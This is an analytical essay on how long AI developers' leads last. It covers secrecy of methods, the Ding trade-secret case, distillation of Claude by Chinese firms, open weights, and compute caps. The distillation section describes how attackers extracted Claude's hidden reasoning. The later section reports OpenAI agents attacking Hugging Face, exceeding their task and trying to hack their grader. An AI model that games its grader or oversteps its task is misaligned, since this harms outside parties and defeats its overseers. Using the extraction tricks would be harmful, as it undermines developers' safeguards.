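Bowman wasn't sure how much secrecy about methods would matter while AI still couldn't do every remote job. He expected it to matter a lot afterwards, and thought a developer should invest in it early, "if only as practice".

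### Learning from a product, and finding the same thing independently

A competitor can learn something from a product without seeing the method behind it. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details secret but said it had used reinforcement learning and that longer thinking gave better results. DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025. That was 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full version of o1.

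Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. The lead-time formula predicts that a secret with a tenfold advantage should last about a year if compute and methods each triple every year. This one lasted about four months before DeepSeek published its own method. DeepSeek may also have learned from o1's answers, so the case doesn't show how long the secret would have lasted if OpenAI had never released the model. The four months also leave out the time before September when OpenAI presumably already had the method.

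Secrecy has lasted longer in other fields, but it hasn't stopped outsiders from making the same discoveries. British intelligence worked out public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic, in the early 1970s. American academics found it independently a few years later and published it. They had no British product to study and few former staff to ask. An AI company that sells its models and hires from its competitors can't expect its secrets to last as long.

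### Espionage and the Ding case

A thief can also take confidential documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts evidence from his trial that, while employed at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. US authorities arrested him in March 2024.

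In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage, because the evidence of an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four related investment entities. Ding was still appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

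Ding's theft was amateurish, yet it went on for eleven months at one of the world's largest technology companies, and a trained spy would probably do better. About 2,000 pages of plain text take up 6 megabytes, which a connection of 1 megabit a second can send in 48 seconds. The case is much better evidence that training methods are easy to steal than that stolen methods help a competitor. Ding needed investors, chips and engineers to use the documents, and it isn't clear that anyone ever trained a better model because of them.

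### Whether methods need protecting before weights

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that developers need strong security for algorithmic secrets "years before" they need equally strong security for weights. He thought few people would care in the long run if someone stole GPT-4, because later models would soon make it obsolete. But companies were already working on the methods he expected to lead to superhuman AI, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and a thief could use those in every later model. He thought these breakthroughs would soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large.

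If compute and methods each triple annually, a secret worth a factor of 10 adds about a year to a lead under the lead-time formula, and one worth a factor of 100 adds about two. So Aschenbrenner's claim is plausible as long as the secret lasts. He was also right that reinforcement learning would be important. But DeepSeek produced its own version of OpenAI's method in only four months, and there is no public evidence that it stole the original. Better security might have given OpenAI very little extra time.

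He also forecast that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a prediction that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted that June. That period has passed, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a stolen method looks the same in a finished model as one the developer discovered. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard argues that capable AI spread anyway, through DeepSeek's own innovations and open-weight models only months behind the frontier.

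This makes protecting methods less worthwhile than Aschenbrenner suggests, though still reasonable for secrets that nobody can guess from a product. A developer could also delay the first hints of a new method by using it internally for longer before selling anything based on it.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could raise e for whoever has it. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. For that to happen, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human work will hold up progress. AI must also become more efficient quickly enough, or the same amount of AI labour will be spread over more tasks.

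Tadepalli tests the second condition by dividing the annual growth in efficiency by the annual growth in research staff, both measured in natural logarithms. The result, 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, is barely above the threshold of 1, at which each doubling of research effort produces enough efficiency gains to sustain the next doubling. The first condition is met by a wider margin, at 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

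Uncertainty about the history of e accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in this result, more than all the other inputs combined. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year would raise the ratio from 1.07 to 2.7, if efficiency in use grew as fast as efficiency in training. Tadepalli used a rate of only 1.09, taken from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. That rate counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, and it would lower the ratio to 0.1, so the acceleration would die out.

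Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could hold progress back even if AI had plenty of ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. A developer with A = 10 and T = 10 has a capability of 100. If its AI researchers raise A to 1,000, nothing changes, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. If it then gets ten times the training compute, capability rises to 100 × 100 = 10,000, compared with 1,000 under the old methods. A follower that stole the new methods but stayed at T = 10 would gain nothing. In a world like this, control over chips protects a lead much better than secrecy does.

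A developer's lead in time can shrink even as its advantage in effective compute grows, because followers will have automated researchers too. Suppose Corvane has ten times a follower's effective compute and both improve ninefold a year, which puts the follower 12.6 months behind. Corvane's AI then doubles the pace of its research, so Corvane improves 81-fold a year. Six months later the follower gets equally useful AI, perhaps from an open-weight model, and also starts improving 81-fold a year. During those six months Corvane improves ninefold and the follower threefold, so Corvane's advantage grows from 10 to 30. But at the new pace the follower can match Corvane's current model in ln 30 / ln 81 ≈ 0.77 years, or 9.3 months, which is over three months less than before.

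A follower with far fewer chips couldn't run as many AI researchers, so its research would probably speed up less. It could still use the ones it had to work out how a competitor's product does something new, testing hundreds of guesses that a human team wouldn't have time for. A method like OpenAI's might then be hard to keep secret for even four months.

Automation could also help a developer keep secrets, because fewer people would need to know each method and AI systems that do research don't leave for competitors. But AI agents work through written instructions, notes and code, so findings that were once partly in people's memories would all be in files. Anthropic's plan to keep central records of its critical AI development by January 2027 should make theft easier to detect, but a thief who reached those records could find several years of methods in one place. Those files would be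 much smaller than the weights, and if a company protected its weights at SL4 but its methods only at SL2, an ordinary criminal gang could steal the methods.

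## Copying a model through its answers, and models that are given away

Weight security doesn't stop a competitor from learning from a model's answers. The competitor only has to be a customer, while someone stealing weights or secret methods has to get into the developer's systems or recruit a person who works there. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and weight security doesn't keep competitors from using those.

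### From a customer's questions to a trained model

In distillation, a "student" model trains on answers written by a stronger "teacher" model. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate in April. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

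Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese developers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the developers mostly used proxy services known as "transfer stations". These services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use keys stolen from real customers. According to Uren, students, professors and hobbyists use the same services and pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, so a distiller's requests arrive mixed with ordinary ones. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, which a busy software company with a few AI agents might also send.

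A distiller can also get Claude's answers without writing its own prompts. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept copies.

Distillers especially want a model's reasoning before it answers, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic hides most of Claude's reasoning, so distillers try to trick Claude into revealing it. Alibaba added an instruction to each request telling Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Claude returns a coded reference to the reasoning it withholds. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved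 these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions.

The distiller then cleans the collection. Z.ai used Claude itself to clean 770,609 exchanges in ten days. The last step is training, and in the simplest kind the student learns to predict the teacher's text as it would any other training text. Developers can also use the teacher to set tasks for reinforcement learning and to grade the student's attempts.

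The collection of answers doesn't have to be large. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on the resulting 10,750 examples. The researchers also warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

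### Why selling access exposes a model

Anthropic counted the exchanges that it could attribute to each developer. The last column divides each count by the length of the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
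| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If Claude's replies to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 terabytes of text, slightly more data than a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of such a file for 93 days, but a developer would lose customers if it slowed its answers to that rate. Inference verification, which checks that each reply came from the model, doesn't help either, because a distiller wants genuine replies.

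The answers would also be cheap. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens cost $6 million at the official price and as little as $600,000 through a reseller. Training a student the size of Kimi K2 on them once would take

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP,

about 2% of the compute in K2's main training run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argued in February that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it. They probably do, since the distiller needs a good student to begin with, and reinforcement learning can take far more compute than imitation. But the American developer's own chips do the expensive work of writing the answers.

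### The September advisory and China's position

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges. Anthropic's figure for Alibaba alone is much higher, so the agencies probably understated the scale.

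The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no direct evidence that the government directed the campaigns. The agencies also linked DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and listed GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models it targeted. DeepSeek published R1 about half a year before GPT-5 or Grok 4 came out, so those two can only have helped with later versions.

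The agencies also said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. The same objection applies to any estimate based on FLOP alone, including the $6 million to $8 million calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Chinese officials had already given their main answer in July, when American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu. According to a US official's account in the Reuters investigation, they defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. In April, the Chinese embassy had called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the advisory, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain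 Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

The Chinese defence is right about the technique but doesn't address the complaint about false identities and stolen keys. Borrowing also happens in the other direction. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, though the weights of those models were published deliberately.

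### Whether distillation closed the gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up so much. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three have reasons to favor their explanations. If distillation is the main reason, the United States can hope to widen the gap by blocking it, while people close to Chinese developers would naturally want credit for their own work.

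The lead-time formula can't show whether distillation explains China's short lag, because methods that spread quickly would explain it equally well. The best evidence would come from comparing two copies of one student model, trained identically except that only one was trained on the teacher's answers. Researchers have made this comparison with small models.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights, on worked solutions from three commercial models. It reports the share of problems each copy then solved on two mathematics tests.

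| What the student trained on | School-level problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions made a very large difference on the easier test, but on the harder one they added only 1 to 5 points to the student's score from training on final answers. A student this small may be unable to learn from difficult solutions, however clear, which would explain why distillation into larger models produces bigger gains. The untrained student's near-zero scores also suggest that it failed partly because it didn't answer in the expected form, which would exaggerate the gains.

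Long tasks are harder to teach by imitation, because a student model that makes one early mistake ends up in a situation the teacher's example never covered. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by letting the student query a stronger model for advice while it attempts the task, then training the student on its own attempts with the advice as a guide. After this training, the student scored 59.8 without the adviser, compared with 55.4 when it was trained to imitate the adviser's replies and 47.5 when it had the advice but no distillation. With 9 billion weights, it came within 0.3 points of a 35-billion-weight model on standard tests of coding agents. The larger model is far from the frontier, so the result is better evidence that skills transfer than that a student can equal the best teachers.

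Anthropic found in its own research that distillation gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A distilled model could also help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

A copy may lack some of the original model's abilities. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did well on general tests, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on a test of attacks on the Chrome browser, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Those models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 of 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none. The Decoder suggests that Claude's safeguards had blocked most answers about hacking, so K3 could not learn from them. This is compatible with Anthropic's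 finding, since better general reasoning can help with hacking without bringing the student up to the teacher's level.

Within three months, however, Moonshot AI had trained K3 further with much more reinforcement learning, and the model's score on the company's own hacking test rose from 33.3% to 90.5%. The teacher model's refusals therefore delayed K3's hacking ability by a few months at most, because a capable developer can train its model in the missing skill itself.

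### Defences and what they cost customers

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, tries to trace them to one organisation and bans them together. The American agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Distillers adapt quickly. MiniMax, for example, redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

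Detection also flags innocent customers. Suppose that 3,500 of Corvane's million accounts belong to a distiller, and that Corvane's detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 3,150 of the distiller's accounts and 9,965 others, so about three in four flagged accounts belong to customers who have done nothing wrong. If Corvane bans every flagged account, it loses many of its heaviest users.

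As a gentler measure, the agencies suggest giving suspicious accounts worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning. If Corvane told a distiller that its answers were being degraded, the distiller would switch to another account. SecureWorld objects that legitimate heavy users might wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. A hospital or bank that got worse answers could make a bad decision based on them.

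Anthropic asks some suspicious accounts to verify their identity. Honest users lose some privacy and time to these checks, and Uren reports that resellers' agents will travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can pass them in person. The checks also don't affect transcripts that a distiller buys from a vendor.

Hiding the reasoning is harder to evade, but it also gives every customer less information. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes it harder for a programmer to see where an answer went wrong. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stops new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, because attackers use such edits to expose it, though some honest developers will want to make the same edits. *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned a worthwhile amount from summaries, though less than from full reasoning,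 and generally learned even less from answers alone. Hiding the reasoning would not block an adviser's suggestions of the kind used in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*.

A developer can also mark its answers with a statistical watermark, a faint pattern in the choice of words. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), this helps identify distilled content afterwards. It might support a lawsuit or sanctions, but by then the student model has already been trained on the answers.

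Safeguards sometimes prevent distillation. Z.ai tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, where they judged the safeguards to be weaker. As with theft, attackers blocked by one developer move on to another. In April, the White House promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would worry Chinese developers much.

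The most reliable defence is to limit who can use the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. But these limits can fail. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview without permission had it for about two weeks, long enough to collect many times 5,000 answers.

Outsiders can't distil a model that Corvane uses only internally, and each month that Corvane delays a release delays any copy by about a month. An internal model earns no money directly, but it can contribute indirectly by speeding up research or by acting as the teacher for a smaller model that Corvane sells. Outsiders can then distil only the smaller model. If competitors sell something better, though, Corvane loses the income that pays for its next training run.

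### Weights that anyone can download

Distillation gives a capability to one more company. If that company publishes its model, anyone can get the capability, including groups that could not have run a distillation campaign themselves.

A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers, ban some of them, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses all of these powers once it publishes the model, as AISI explains, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines. A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which only occasionally refused a hacking task and complied after a few repeated attempts.

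Published models are also cheap to use. For one simulated attack on a company network, AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

There are good reasons to publish anyway. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study its weights directly. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. These benefits make it harder for a government to forbid publication. Weight security is irrelevant to a developer that has decided to publish.

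### Moonshot AI's attempt to remove a skill

A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. The company had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

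Moonshot AI then tested versions trained with and without the material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

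| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, before removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement over K3. Presumably most of the skill comes from general programming ability, which a company that wants to sell a coding model can't remove.

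Moonshot AI aimed only for its open weights not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports the company's argument that open models help more organisations inspect their own software. As closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot can publish more dangerous models and still meet its goal. People who download K3.1 Pro can also train it on security material, and may recover much of the hacking ability the company removed. Even if they don't, DeepSeek's open model scores higher on the same test.

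Leaving out specialised knowledge could have a larger effect for biological weapons than it did for hacking, if a model needs knowledge that ordinary coding and reasoning don't supply. The Kimi scores can't show whether it would, and Anthropic's finding that distilled reasoning helps in biology is a reason for caution.

### How much is left for theft protection

The value of protecting weights depends heavily on what the developer does with the model.

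| Who can use the model | How others can get its abilities | What theft protection achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff | Theft, leaked methods, independent training | Most of the delay that security can buy |
| Selected customers | The same, and misuse of a customer's access | Nearly as much, if the developer watches access closely |
| Anyone who pays | The same, and distillation from the first day | Keeps out exact copies while approximate ones develop |
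| Anyone, by download | A copy of the file | Nothing |

Even when a developer sells access to a model, its weights are still worth protecting from theft. A stolen copy works immediately and at full strength, whereas a model distilled from the original's answers takes months to train and may be weak where the original refused to answer. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly competitors publish a model that is just as good, and they took only 64 days to match Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

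Suppose Corvane finishes a model in January, puts it on sale in April, and a rival releases a comparable open-weight model in July. From January to March, theft is the only way to get the model itself. From April to June, theft protection keeps rivals from getting an exact copy while they train on the model's answers. From July, theft protection no longer keeps the ability from anyone. If the rival had needed those answers to catch up, keeping the model internal would have extended the protected period, but Corvane would have gone longer without income. If the rival would have reached the same level by July anyway, Corvane would have given up its sales without delaying the rival.

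## Risks that theft protection leaves in place, and whether caps would remove them

Even if Corvane stops others from stealing its weights or training their own models on its model's answers, it still has the model. The argument for weight security assumes that the developer will use its lead to make its own models safe, but stopping theft doesn't make that any more likely.

### Dangers inside a well-guarded developer

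OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone having stolen their weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he doesn't treat the attack as OpenAI's failure alone and acknowledges that milder incidents have happened at his own company. Network restrictions that slow down a thief would also slow down agents like these, but wouldn't make them less likely to attack.

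Checking whether a model is safe also gets harder once AI does much of the research. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic warns that by that point, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Corvane could protect a model at SL4 and still rely on safety tests that the model helped write.

The people in charge of the model could misuse it too. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the public product, and an insider might secretly alter a model. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that developers ensure that even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, can't use it to cause a catastrophe. It suggests an internal usage policy, monitoring, and dividing up access so that no one can get around the rules alone. These are recommendations to the industry, not commitments.

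Some of these measures overlap with weight security. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights hinders a single rogue executive as much as a spy. But the rule does little against a group of leaders who agree with each other and can dismiss whoever runs the monitoring. Strict secrecy also means fewer employees know what the company is doing with its best model, which could make the power grabs described in *AI-Enabled Coups* easier.

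Theft protection doesn't slow the developer's progress either, except through its cost. According to AP (2026), the independent monitoring group METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the company's August report, agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and a company that is late to notice it has crossed a threshold will also be late to slow down.

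### A lead of a few months

Supporters of weight security can reply that a secure lead gives a careful developer time to slow down. Anthropic's promise to delay its work when it is in the lead is the most specific version of this idea. The promise applies if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its significant lead.

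Anthropic may already meet the condition about its own models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company told investors it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not its current ones. A day earlier, it had written, while expressing uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But together they let Anthropic say that the threshold has been met and that no "highly capable" model exists yet, so whether the promise applies depends on what Anthropic considers "imminent".

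The condition about competitors is much harder to meet. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its competitors haven't released. Good security at those companies makes that evidence harder to get, so if every developer had excellent security, the leader might never learn that its lead was big enough to let it wait.

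Suppose Corvane does know that it is five months ahead, and considers any lead over three months significant. If it stops while its rivals continue at the same speed, its promise lapses after two months. If the rivals had been learning from its work, it might have about four months, since catching up with a stopped leader takes twice as long in Gan's main example. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but Corvane can't get that much time from its own lead.

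Anthropic has nevertheless used some of its lead. It postponed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted the time to protect the new weights better and improve the model's alignment. No security incident forced the delay. If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, a six-week delay used almost half its lead.

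This delay is the best evidence so far for the seventh premise, since Anthropic slowed down voluntarily and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. But part of the delay was for security rather than for making the model itself safer, and Anthropic's rivals didn't have to wait.

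Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this wait is far too short. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that self-improving AI would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, and even then the waits would total 84 days.

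Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei proposes a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days with each model generation. Over six generations, that adds up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter because developers could continue their research with older models while they waited. Even so, the comparison suggests that a common rule could provide much more time than one company acting alone.

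### Anthropic's turn towards limiting the pace

In February 2026 Karnofsky reported almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. A compute cap would be one way to do this.

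Anthropic took a similar position in October, when it added a policy goal to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It said its existing proposals focus on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, and that policymakers might also need to target the pace of development directly. "Speed itself could become an important risk factor," it wrote. By early December, it did not appear to have published either the proposal, which is due on 15 January 2027, or its reasons for not making one.

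In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests what he calls an early outline of a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are so great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In September he had explained that pacing means making sure companies take enough time over safety, not halting training.

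Amodei's reasons count against a cap that halts progress, but a cap fixed in FLOP might only slow it. In Anthropic's illustrative example, progress is ninefold in a year, with a threefold gain from more compute and another threefold gain from better methods. A law that froze the compute for the largest runs would leave only the gain from methods, so a year's progress would take two years. If automated research then made methods improve ninefold a year, progress would return to its original pace. A government could also let the cap rise on a schedule. Amodei hasn't proposed this, but his objections don't rule it out.

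Some critics think Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shouldn't be setting the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone equally would keep the leader in front. That gives governments a reason to write the rule themselves, though a rule isn't necessarily bad because a company has an interest in it.

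Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic needs the lead. Amodei wants to pull the industry towards better safety practices by example, and argues that the leading company does this most effectively. But he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from behind. Mowshowitz concludes that racing for both capability and safety is not worthwhile, because he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. If he is right, weight security protects a lead that the developer should not have sought.

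### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. They believe that AI smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. They would stop its development until researchers learn how, which could take decades.

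| Size of training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance reporting of code and data, approved methods only, and consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban would cover models much smaller than current frontier models. Kimi K2's main training run used about three times the compute limit. The 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025 could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

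To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, at first mostly in person. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent large training runs while still letting a company run models for its customers.

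The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, alternatives to machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. They admit that a few researchers using ordinary computers might escape notice.

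Scher and colleagues disagree with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly, but they expect early automated researchers to be too weak to solve the hardest alignment problems, or too untrustworthy to rely on. They concede that a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed with a plan that relies on such researchers, but call it an irresponsible gamble. If they are right, a lead of a few months is nearly useless, however well the developer protects it, and a cap has to last far longer than most technology laws do.

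### How quickly better methods would erode a cap

The lead-time formula also gives the life of a cap. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods and the law allows 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. Compute per run can't grow, so c = 1. If methods improve threefold a year, a run at the legal limit can produce the dangerous model after

T = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so the table includes several margins. The improvement rate of 10 is Epoch AI's best guess for all training, and the rate of 20 is Scher's separate forecast for followers catching up. The rate of 1.2 is an assumption about what a strict research ban might achieve.

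| Yearly improvement in methods | Cap at 1/10 of the dangerous amount | Cap at 1/100 | Cap at 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12.6 years | 25.3 years | 37.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

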